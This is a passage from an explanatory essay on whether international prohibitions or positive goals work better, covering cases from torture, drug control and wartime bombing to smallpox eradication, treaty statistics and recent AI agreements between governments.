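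The list is also weaker evidence than it seems. It contains only norms the Commission had already called peremptory, and Tladi says the Commission did not check each one against its new criteria. More importantly, the definition favours bans because it requires a norm to allow no exceptions. A duty that depends on available resources has exceptions built in, so it could hardly qualify. During a famine, for example, a government can still refrain from torture but may be unable to feed everyone. The list therefore shows that bans are better suited to this legal status, not that they attract wider agreement or better compliance.

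Because the ban on torture is peremptory, India has to obey it whether or not it ratifies the convention. Ratification studies that compare members with non-members therefore measure only what joining adds. If the ban has changed what governments everywhere consider acceptable, these studies would largely miss it. Hathaway acknowledges that treaties might have such a general effect.

But the ban's legal rank has not ended torture, even in countries with strong courts. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA waterboarded at least three prisoners and subjected others to beatings, sleep deprivation and confinement in small boxes. The United States had joined the torture convention in 1994. In 2002 government lawyers advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was about as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. *Change of Peremptory Norms of General International Law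 (Jus Cogens)*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, describes the ban as having been in danger of erosion.

The government never claimed a right to torture but, like Iraq when it denied using gas, denied that it had broken the ban. The Justice Department withdrew the lawyers' definition of torture in 2004, after newspapers had published it. President Barack Obama banned the methods in 2009, and Congress put limits on interrogation into law in 2015. The ban on torture did not protect the prisoners when American officials most wanted to break it, but it probably made the programme harder to defend once the public knew about it.

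## Prohibitions that failed and shared goals that were met

Police can torture prisoners where no outsider will see it, which is one reason so many states break the ban on torture. In his 1990 study of global bans, the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann argued that practical difficulties like this strongly affect which bans succeed. A ban needs committed supporters and money, but police or navies must also be able to stop the forbidden activity.

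### Pirates, slave traders and drug smugglers

Nadelmann found that the bans on piracy, slavery and drug trafficking spread in much the same way. At first, most societies accept the activity under some conditions, and governments often take part in it. Then lawyers, religious groups and other campaigners persuade people that it is evil, and governments gradually stop being openly involved. Next, campaigners press every state to make it a crime and sign treaties against it. If they succeed, police in much of the world start to act against it. Under some bans, the activity eventually survives only on a small scale in obscure places.

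The ban on piracy mostly reached that last stage. Queen Elizabeth I invested in Francis Drake's raids on Spanish shipping, but in 1856 the main European powers agreed to stop licensing private ships to attack enemy trade. Pirates also need ships, harbours and buyers for stolen cargo, which are hard to hide from a navy. Where nobody polices the coast, as in Somalia around 2010, piracy can return.

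The ban on the Atlantic slave trade took much more force. Britain outlawed its own slave trade in 1807, then paid, persuaded or forced other countries to end theirs. Brazil passed a ban in 1831, largely to satisfy the British, but traders then landed more than half a million enslaved Africans there. That traffic collapsed only after 1850, when British warships seized slave ships in Brazilian waters and Brazil began to enforce a new law. In a 1999 study, Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for 60 years. Downs and colleagues would expect a ban this deep to need that kind of enforcement.

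Drug smuggling has never come close to the last stage. Drug dealing has all the features that Nadelmann thought make bans least effective: it takes little equipment or skill, is easy to hide, has no victim likely to call the police, and serves customers who will not accept a substitute.

### The drug conventions

Three UN conventions require governments to limit listed drugs to medical and scientific use. According to the United Nations, the 1961 convention has 186 members, the 1971 convention has 184, and the 1988 convention against trafficking has 192. Their membership is about as broad as that of the chemical weapons ban.

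But drug use keeps growing. UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026) reports that about 331 million people used drugs in 2024, or 6.2 percent of those aged 15 to 64, compared with 5.2 percent a decade earlier. The number of users rose by 34 percent. In a United Nations transcript, Chloé Carpentier, who led the research, attributed part of this rise to population growth and better data. At the 2014 rate, there would have been about 278 million users in 2024, so population growth explains a little over a third of the increase. Nobody has published a similar figure for the effect of better data.

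Cocaine production has grown even faster. It reached 4,100 tons in 2024, more than four times as much as in 2014, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*.

Afghanistan offers the best recent evidence that a drug ban can work. The Taliban banned opium in 2022, and Afghan production fell by 95 percent the next year. In 2025 world production was still more than 70 percent below its 2022 level, according to UNODC's *List of findings*. However, traffickers appear to be turning to synthetic opioids, some of them stronger than fentanyl. The opium ban may be moving the trade towards drugs that are harder to control, because governments can spot poppy fields from the air but not laboratories in garages.

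The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the conventions, considers them a success. In the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), the board points out that very little of the legal supply now reaches the illegal market. Governments send the board estimates of how much of each drug they need, and exporters can check orders against them. This achievement resembles that of the ozone regime, which also controls a small number of licensed companies. The conventions have been much less effective against people who operate without a licence.

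The drug conventions also aim to make sure that patients can get the medicines they need, and that has gone badly too. INCB (2026) reports that people in North America and Europe still consume most of the world's morphine and similar painkillers, although there is enough raw material for everyone. So within these treaties, the ban has not clearly worked better than the positive goal.

Defenders of bans can reasonably reply that drug prohibition is only partly a prohibition. It forbids smuggling and drug use, but it also requires governments to find and stop smugglers and users. A government that did nothing would break the conventions, so by that test they belong partly with the shared goals. Most weapons bans, by contrast, mainly restrict what governments do themselves. The drug conventions also took time to become so strict. *Change is Possible*, by Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter, describes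 regulation as the key principle of international drug control until 1961.

Even so, governments are moving away from the rules without leaving the treaties, so the number of members does not reflect the change. Canada legalised cannabis for recreational use in 2018 and remains a member of all three. Bolivia left the 1961 convention but rejoined in 2013 with a reservation that allows people to chew coca leaf. Members of the UN commission on drugs had always adopted resolutions by consensus, but in 2024 they adopted two by vote, and in 2025 they requested votes on every draft. Bewley-Taylor and Fitzmaurice (2018) suggest that the drug regime has been slower to adapt to new circumstances than the environmental treaties.

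### Bombers and submarines

On 29 July 1899, the conference in The Hague that banned gas shells also banned, for five years, dropping bombs "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, had argued against making the bombing ban permanent. A drifting balloon would drop its bombs at random, he said, but a craft that could steer might someday hit its targets precisely and shorten wars. American officials have used much the same argument about autonomous weapons.

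The ban expired in 1905, two years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Governments renewed it in 1907, but by then aircraft looked useful. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the renewal, according to *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, a page on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. The renewal was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force. It covered only wars in which every country fighting had joined it, so it did not apply in either world war. In March 1945 American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night.

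This is hard to explain with Schelling's theory of focal points, because "no bombs from the air" is at least as clear a line as "no gas". The bombing ban also had the same date, authors and legal form as the ban on gas shells. The most obvious difference is that bombers became much more valuable to armies than gas did.

The rules on submarines formally lasted longer. Under a 1930 treaty, a submarine had to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking it, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Governments restated the rule in London in 1936 with no expiry date. Germany joined that November, and the agreement eventually had 53 members, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936).

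A submarine's main advantage is that its enemy cannot see it. To follow the rule, it had to surface beside a ship that might be armed and would certainly have a radio, and it had no room to take the ship's crew aboard. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. The commander seems to have disobeyed orders, but within about a year Germany had largely abandoned the rule. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

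After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the submarine rules. It did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had testified that his own submarines did the same in the Pacific.

In a 1997 article, *Which Norms Matter?*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared the limits on gas, submarines and bombing in the Second World War. He judged the submarine rules the strongest of the three as written, but they collapsed early in the war while the ban on gas held. He thinks armed forces kept the rules that fitted how they already planned to fight. Germany's submarine officers had trained to attack merchant shipping, while few generals had built their plans around gas. With only three cases, it is hard to rule out the simpler explanation that gas was less useful, but under either explanation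 the wording of the rules mattered little.

### Outlawing war

In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". Fifteen governments signed in Paris that August, and more than 60 states eventually joined, including Germany, Italy and Japan. The pact had no inspectors, court or penalties. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

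Most historians have treated the pact as a joke, or at least a warning. Oona Hathaway, whose study of human rights treaties found so little effect, and the philosopher Scott Shapiro defend it in *The Internationalists* (2017). They accept that it failed to prevent war but argue that it ended the right of conquest. Before 1928, a state that won a war could legally keep the land it took. After the pact, other governments had a reason to refuse to recognise such gains, as the United States did over Manchuria in 1932.

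Hathaway and Shapiro counted conquests since 1816. Until 1928, the average state had a 1.33 percent chance each year of losing territory to a conqueror, or about once in 75 years. After 1948 the chance was 0.17 percent, or about once in 590 years. The area conquered each year fell even more.

Critics accept that conquest declined but doubt that the pact caused it. The decline begins after the Second World War, when nuclear weapons, American alliances and the United Nations also appeared, and when trade was making land less important to a country's wealth. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the peace settlement treated 1928 as a dividing line, because the losers had to return most of what they had seized since then, while older conquests usually stood. But Japan lost Taiwan and Korea, which it had taken decades before the pact, and the Soviet Union kept the Baltic states, which it had annexed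 in 1940. Given such large exceptions, it seems more likely that the winners decided which conquests to reverse.

Another objection concerns what counts as conquest. In a 2020 article, the political scientist Dan Altman found that attempts to conquer whole countries have become rare since 1945, but that states still often seize small areas and hope the owner will not fight for them.

Hathaway and Shapiro are probably right that the pact changed the law and the law had some effect. In October 2022, 143 states voted at the UN to reject Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions, and very few governments have recognised it. But Russia still held much of that land. The pact may be like the early bans on gas, which also failed in the next war but which later governments built on. If so, its benefits appeared only after about 20 years and a world war.

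### Smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it. Members agreed the next year but provided little money. In 1966 they approved a serious programme by a margin of only two votes, because many doubted it could work and rich countries disliked the cost. The programme began in 1967, when the disease was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year.

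The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in every affected country. In Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege ran short of vaccine, so his team looked for new cases and vaccinated the people around each one, leaving the virus nobody to infect. This stopped the outbreaks with far fewer doses, and the WHO programme gradually adopted the method elsewhere.

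The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. WHO's members declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The programme cost about $300 million, two-thirds of it from the affected countries, and saved the world an estimated $1 billion or more a year in vaccination and treatment.

The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine to the eradication effort. During the same years, it was preparing smallpox as a weapon, in breach of the biological weapons ban. It had selfish reasons both for helping to meet the shared goal and for breaking the prohibition. Eradication protected Soviet citizens from outbreaks like the one that a traveller returning from India had started in Moscow in 1959–60, and the weapon promised an advantage over the United States that no inspector would find.

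### The Millennium and Sustainable Development Goals

In 2000 world leaders adopted the declaration that led to the eight Millennium Development Goals, most of which had a deadline of 2015. The best known was to halve the 1990 share of people in extreme poverty, and the world met it about five years early. In developing countries, the share living on less than $1.25 a day fell from 47 percent in 1990 to 14 percent in 2015.

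The goals did not cause most of that. By World Bank estimates, China accounted for nearly two-thirds of the worldwide fall in the number of extremely poor people, and much of China's progress came before 2000. Jan Vandemoortele, one of the UN officials who drew up the goals, later explained that they were mostly set on the assumption that the trends of the 1970s and 1980s would continue. The selection effect can therefore apply to goals as well as bans.

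The evidence on health is better. John McArthur and Krista Rasmussen compared progress after 2000 with earlier trends and estimated that faster progress had saved 21 to 30 million lives by 2015. About two-thirds of these were in sub-Saharan Africa, so China does not explain the result. They found little sign of faster progress on hunger or drinking water.

The goals may not have caused even this improvement. Much of it came from new money for vaccines, malaria nets and HIV drugs, including a large American programme that President George W. Bush announced in 2003. Some of that money might have come without the goals. The world also missed the target of cutting the child death rate by two-thirds. The rate fell by a little over half.

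In 2015 governments replaced the eight goals with 17 Sustainable Development Goals, divided into 169 targets for 2030. The latest count, in the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), covers the 139 targets with enough data:

| Progress | Share of targets |
| --- | --- |
| On track or met | 15% |
| Moderate | 21% |
| Marginal | 32% |
| None | 17% |
| Worse than in 2015 | 15% |

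This count makes the goals look slightly worse than they are, because many lives can improve even when a target is far off track. The United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) reports that about 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, down from 6.1 million in 2015, and calls the decline far too slow to meet the 2030 target. But progress on poverty has clearly weakened, with the share of people in extreme poverty falling by only about three percentage points since 2015, to 10 percent. Aid from rich countries fell by 23 percent in 2025, the largest drop on record.

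### Air safety

Governments also cooperate on positive duties that few people notice. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, which has 193 members, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for pilots' licences, runway markings, radio calls and much else. Member governments have to license pilots, train inspectors and run air traffic control.

Countries have good reasons to follow shared aviation rules. A pilot gains nothing by using a different radio procedure from everyone else, and a country whose aircraft fall below the minimum standards can lose the right to fly them to other countries. The United States and the European Union both restrict airlines from countries with poor safety oversight. These restrictions work rather like the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol.

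Governments have, on average, put in place roughly 70 percent of what a good safety system needs, according to the organisation's audits. Flying has still become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Much of this improvement came from better engines and instruments, which the shared rules helped to spread.

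### Why some goals succeed

Smallpox eradication had several advantages. Everyone could agree on what success meant, because zero cases, like zero weapons, is a clear end point. The cost was small, and WHO was responsible for the whole campaign. No industry profited from smallpox, so none lobbied against eradicating it. The Millennium health targets had some of these advantages too, with numerical goals, deadlines and new funds for particular diseases. The Sustainable Development Goals have far more targets, no single body responsible for them and shrinking aid. Some also threaten powerful industries, as the Paris Agreement does.

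However, WHO's earlier campaign against malaria had a clear end point, one body in charge, no obvious losers and more money than the smallpox programme. WHO still gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969, after mosquitoes in many places had become resistant to the insecticide DDT. In 1988 WHO's members resolved to eradicate polio by 2000, and donors have since spent about $20 billion on the effort. Cases fell by more than 99 percent, but the wild virus was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

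Smallpox was unusually easy to find because nearly everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, and the virus did not live in animals. By contrast, only about one in 200 people infected with polio becomes paralysed, so the virus can spread widely before anyone notices. Nadelmann's point about crimes also applies to diseases, since health workers searching for polio have much the same problem as police searching for drugs.

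## What the cases have in common and what treaty statistics show

Anyone who contrasts smallpox with polio, or poison gas with bombers, has chosen the cases already knowing how they turned out. Statistics covering many treaties reduce this selection bias but have other problems.

### Pooling 82 studies

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a review of every quantitative study they could find on whether treaties achieve their aims. They went through 24,096 records and kept 224 studies, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the team analysed 53 treaties.

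The studies measured different outcomes, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic. A Z-statistic is usually the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose one treaty cuts child labour by 10 percentage points with a standard error of 5, and another cuts it by 1 point with a standard error of 0.25. Their Z-statistics are 2 and 4. The second treaty scores higher, even though its effect is a tenth as large, because researchers could measure it more precisely. Z-statistics are therefore better evidence of whether treaties have an effect than of how large that effect is.

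In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. An average near zero can still include one great success, such as the Montreal Protocol, among many disappointments, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties have not been studied rigorously enough to tell whether they worked.

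The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. The pooled studies linked it to worse human rights practices, more child labour and no improvement in health. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign for diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they break their promises. But some of the evidence consists of ratings based on Amnesty International's reports, so the rising standards that Fariss described may have distorted those ratings. Simmons also found the opposite, so it would be rash to conclude that the convention caused harm.

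Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as fines or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. But if Downs and colleagues are right, governments add enforcement mainly when a treaty demands a lot, so the ambition of those treaties may explain some of their better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because a country that breaks them soon loses business anyway.

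Treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries also seemed to work better than those negotiated by hundreds. Poirier and Hoffman think large groups may weaken a text until everyone can accept it. If so, getting more states to agree to a rule may reduce its effect on what they do.

We can learn little about arms control from the review. It covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes New START and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It also relied on studies that compare many countries numerically, and secret weapons programmes are too rare to study that way. Outside nuclear arms control, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major arms agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, too few for statistics to show much. They are the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty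 limiting conventional forces in Europe, which its members have abandoned.

The review also does not compare bans with goals. Its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists comparisons by policy area, enforcement, type of outcome, number of countries and study design. Trade treaties and human rights treaties both contain many prohibitions, such as trade rules against raising a tariff above an agreed level, but human rights treaties did much worse. Sorting the studies by the clause each one tested would be worthwhile, although the bans and goals would still differ in many ways besides their form.

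Oddly, effects were largest when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing, much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from entry into force. Hoffman takes this as evidence that treaties work by changing attitudes during the negotiations. Another explanation is that governments sign once they have already changed their policies.

### Does signing change a government?

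Political scientists have argued over this question using a prohibition in finance. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. A government running out of foreign currency may badly want to break that promise. The Fund does not directly reward countries for accepting the article or punish them for refusing, and a country that has accepted it cannot formally withdraw.

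In 2000 Simmons found that countries that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than otherwise similar countries. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Von Stein reanalysed Simmons's data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. The raw gap was larger. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76 percent (1,326 of 1,746) for the others.

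But much of the change came before countries signed. Starting about four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent. This is partly because the Fund encourages governments to lift their restrictions first.

A government's determination to run an open economy might explain both why it signed and how it later behaved, but nobody can measure that determination directly. After a statistical correction for such hidden causes, the estimated effect of signing was much smaller. Signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to bring back restrictions in the first year after lifting them, and made almost no difference after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens out governments that would not have complied.

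Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. A government that expects to be held to its word will sign only if it thinks it can comply, and once it has signed, it has more reason to keep complying. It may also lift restrictions before signing because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for that improvement.

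They also found that the correction for hidden causes made surprisingly little difference. The new model put the largest effect of signing at 12.9 points with the correction and 16.4 points without it. Most of the drop from Simmons's 27 points therefore came from other changes to the model, especially to how it handled the time since a country's last restriction.

Simmons and Hopkins preferred to pair each new signatory with a non-signatory that had similar past restrictions, income, openness to foreign capital and other characteristics. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 43 points.

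Hidden differences between the pairs could still explain part of this, but signing probably had some effect. Even on the smallest estimates, it cut the chance that a country would return to restrictions a year after lifting them from 24 to 11 percent. More discouragingly, researchers using the same data disagreed about whether the effect lasted more than a year, even though the rule was fairly clear and they had 30 years of data, which is far more evidence than exists on any weapons ban.

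Warren and colleagues later found that the effect of signing Article VIII depended on whether the government's political orientation changed afterward, in either direction. A commitment may therefore last only as long as the coalition that made it stays in power, as the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement illustrates.

### Data on what treaties require

Researchers have more recently coded the contents of treaties, a step towards comparing bans with goals. *Do Human Rights Treaty Obligations Matter For Ratification?* (2023) measures how many demanding obligations the ten core human rights treaties contain, and finds that this affects whether states ratify them. That fits the idea that governments consider how much a rule will burden them. But both bans and goals can be demanding, so the result does not show which form states prefer.

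The IEA Database Project at the University of Oregon has coded 152 environmental agreements and 20 protocols and amendments paragraph by paragraph. The University of Michigan's *Continent of International Law* covers rules on duration, monitoring, punishment, disputes and withdrawal. Researchers could use either collection to choose bans and goals that are otherwise similar, but they would still need to find out how states behaved under each clause.

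### The cases side by side

Until someone does that, the best available comparison is rough. The entries below are judgements, and a dash means the column does not really apply. For goals, "value given up" means what members must spend or stop doing to meet them.

| Case | Form of rule | Breadth | Compliance | Durability | Value given up | Substitutes | Clarity of the line | Ease of detection | Cost to outsiders | Payment for compliance |
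| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical weapons | Ban, duty to destroy | 193 states | High, with serious breaches | Damaged in wars | Low for most | Explosives | Clear except tear gas | Fair | Low | Some, for Russia |
| Biological weapons | Ban | 189 states | High, except Soviet Union | Hard to judge | Low for most | Other weapons | Depends on purpose | Poor | Low | Little |
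| Spread of nuclear weapons | Ban | 191 states | High | One exit | High for a few | Allies' protection | Fairly clear | Fair | Varies | Little |
| Nuclear disarmament | Goal | Same 191 states | Partial, disputed | Stalled | Very high | None accepted | Vague | Fair | None | None |
| New START warheads | Ceiling | 2 states | High | Expired in 2026 | Low | Permitted warheads | Clear number | Good until 2020 | – | None |
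| Nuclear tests | Ban, not in force | 179 ratifications | Very high | Held since 1998, except North Korea | Varies | Simulations | Clear except tiny tests | Good except tiny tests | Low | None |
| Blinding lasers | Ban | Includes major powers | High | Untested | Low | Dazzlers | Clear but narrow | Fair | None | None |
| Landmines | Ban | 161 states, few great powers | High | Five exits | Low, higher near Russia | Other weapons | Clear | Fair | Fewer buyers | Little |
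| Mine clearance | Goal | Same 161 states | About half finished | Repeated delays | Money | – | Clear | Good | None | Some |
| CFCs | Ban in stages | 198 members | Very high | Held | Moderate | Good, mostly after 1987 | Clear | Good | Trade limits | Fund |
| HFCs | Ceiling | 176 ratifications | High so far | Too early to judge | Moderate | Good | Clear number | Good | Trade limits from 2033 | Fund |
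| Climate (Paris) | Goal | Almost all states | Far short of the goal | US left twice | Very high | Improving | Clear goal, vague shares | Good | Low | Disputed |
| Torture | Ban | 176 states | Poor | Broken under pressure | Moderate | Better policing | Disputed at the edges | Poor | None | None |
| Social rights | Goal | 173 states | Hard to judge | Hard to judge | Money | – | Vague | Fair | None | Little |
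| Drugs | Ban, duty to police | 186 states | Poor | Eroding | High for users and sellers | Users refuse them | Fairly clear | Poor | Low | Little |
| Atlantic slave trade | Ban | Grew slowly | Poor, then high | Held after enforcement | High | Few accepted | Clear | Fair | British force | British money |
| Bombing from aircraft | Ban | Few great powers | Poor | Failed | High | None as good | Clear | Easy | None | None |
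| Submarine attacks | Ban, duty to rescue | 53 states | Poor | Failed in about a year | High | None as good | Clear | Fair | None | None |
| War (1928 pact) | Ban | Over 60 states | Poor at first | Failed, then revived | High | – | Disputed | Easy | None | None |
| Smallpox | Goal | Most states | Met | Held | Low | – | Clear | Good | None | Donated vaccine |
| Child health (Millennium goals) | Goal | All UN members | Partly met | Weaker since 2015 | Money | – | Clear | Good | None | New health funds |
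| Air safety | Goal | 193 states | Fairly high | Held | Low | – | Clear | Good | Lost routes | Little |

The predictions of Downs and colleagues fit these cases best, since states have mostly complied with bans on things of little value to them. The bans on CFCs and the slave trade took away something more valuable, but trade limits backed the CFC ban and British warships backed the slave trade ban. Finland and Poland are a partial exception, since both gave up their landmines for a time with little threat of punishment.

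This reading has a weakness, because people judge a weapon's value partly by whether armies used it. If the taboo on gas discouraged generals from preparing for gas warfare, as Price argues, then gas had low value partly because the ban succeeded.

Coe and Vaynman's theory also fits fairly well. Outsiders can measure CFCs in the air, and New START's inspectors could count missiles under rules that limited their access. Biological weapons are harder to detect from outside and harder to inspect with limited access. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons why governments never agreed to verify the ban on them: the number of states and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and equipment that also has peaceful uses.

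But bans could fail even when violations were easy to detect, as with the bombing of cities in 1945, when everyone could see who was responsible. The pooled studies are consistent with this, since they found an association with better results for enforcement but not for transparency.

Schelling's reasoning about zero fits the cases less well. It implies that a ban should outlast a limit partway along a scale, yet the ban on bombing failed while New START's limit of 1,550 warheads roughly held until the treaty expired. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) puts clear lines first among the conditions that make arms control more likely to succeed. Most of the successes above have clear rules, but so do several of the worst failures.

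If Sunstein is right, specific goals will do about as well as specific bans, and the smallpox and air safety cases support this. His argument also implies that members of a ban will argue mostly about definitions. That has been true of autonomous weapons, but the Arab governments objected to the chemical weapons ban on grounds of fairness.

States have often disagreed about who should pay, both in the climate talks and over the fund for HFCs. Bans have caused similar trouble where the burden fell on a few states, such as the nuclear powers or Russia's neighbours.

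### What successful bans and goals share

Four conditions seem to help both bans and goals:

- The states that matter most lose little by complying, or can get a good substitute for what they give up.
- Governments can tell what counts as compliance.
- Others can check on them without learning important secrets.
- Someone compensates the losers, or makes it costly to cheat or stay out.

Few cases met all four conditions. Ozone came closest among the bans, and smallpox and air safety came closest among the goals. Most states have kept to the ban on biological weapons with hardly any inspection or payment, so the conditions are not strictly necessary. They seem to matter most when an important state wants to break the rule.

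A similar list by Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen adds campaigners. As *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* describes it, treaties whose aims are not mainly economic need incentives that suit governments, institutions that promote or enforce compliance, and well-funded groups that push for action. The study used this list to explain why a World Health Organization code on recruiting foreign health workers had so little effect. Four years after the code was adopted, most people interviewed about four rich countries said it had not significantly changed policy there.

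Campaigners helped to end the slave trade and ban landmines. They have had much less success against nuclear weapons, so campaigning probably helps more when the other conditions are already favourable.

The form of the rule seems to matter less than these conditions. The limits on HFCs have worked about as well so far as the early rules on CFCs, and the torture ban has roughly as many members as the covenant on social rights. Bans and goals also tend to have similar exit provisions. Finke examined eight arms and environmental agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found that none set criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mainly dealt with members that wanted to leave before the treaty's aim was achieved.

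Bans have some advantages in attracting members and detecting violations, because many of them cost poor governments nothing and a single discovery can prove a violation. These advantages do much less to restrain a powerful state that wants what the ban forbids and expects no punishment.

Even this conclusion is tentative. The table has seven columns that might explain success, including the form of the rule. If each could take only two values, there would be 128 possible combinations, and 22 cases would cover less than a fifth of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. Blinding lasers, for example, had low military value, good substitutes and a narrow ban, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

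The cases are also not independent. Diplomats borrowed wording from earlier gas bans, and the success with CFCs made it easier to limit HFCs. A list of treaties also leaves out most of the negotiations that failed to produce one. In August 2025, for instance, talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in Geneva after 12 days without progress on the text, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. If either bans or goals fail more often at that stage, comparing finished treaties will not show it.

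## What governments have agreed on AI so far

International agreements on AI are too recent to show whether bans last longer than goals. Most of what governments have signed so far sets goals rather than bans.

### Early agreements, 2021 to 2025

The most widely adopted ban on uses of AI is probably one of the least effective. In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Most of it sets goals, but it also rules out using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). It isn't binding, and China accepted it while running one of the world's largest surveillance systems. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.

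In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most capable AI models could cause serious, "even catastrophic" harm. They resolved to identify the risks together and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances. The United States and China both signed the declaration, which contains no bans and is not legally binding.

The United States and China also supported broad goals at the UN in 2024. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI skills. Each country backed the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote.

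At a summit in Seoul that May, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify risk thresholds that the most advanced AI should not cross without effective safeguards. The United States signed but China did not. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that 20 technology organisations made a related voluntary pledge. They promised to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, but each chooses its own level.

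The clearest prohibition of this period came in Lima in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It is worded as a goal of maintaining human control, but it works as a prohibition because a government can comply by not handing the decision to a machine. It required no change from the United States, which had adopted the same policy in 2022. No treaty backs the statement, and there is no way to check compliance.

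The United States and China have not always both endorsed positive goals for AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on making AI inclusive and sustainable, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. Britain complained that the text offered too little practical clarity and neglected national security.

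One treaty from these years does bind its members. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it that day, but China has not signed. Signatories that ratify it must ensure AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but don't have to impose one. The convention exempts national security, so it doesn't cover many of the uses governments care about most.

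### Washington and Shenzhen

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards on AI while Donald Trump resisted curbs. China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered such steps important.

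The U.S. and Chinese governments have not settled on a name for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House said that Xi had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, and the Chinese one refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The statements otherwise match closely, so the disagreement may not matter until someone has to decide what counts as an incident.

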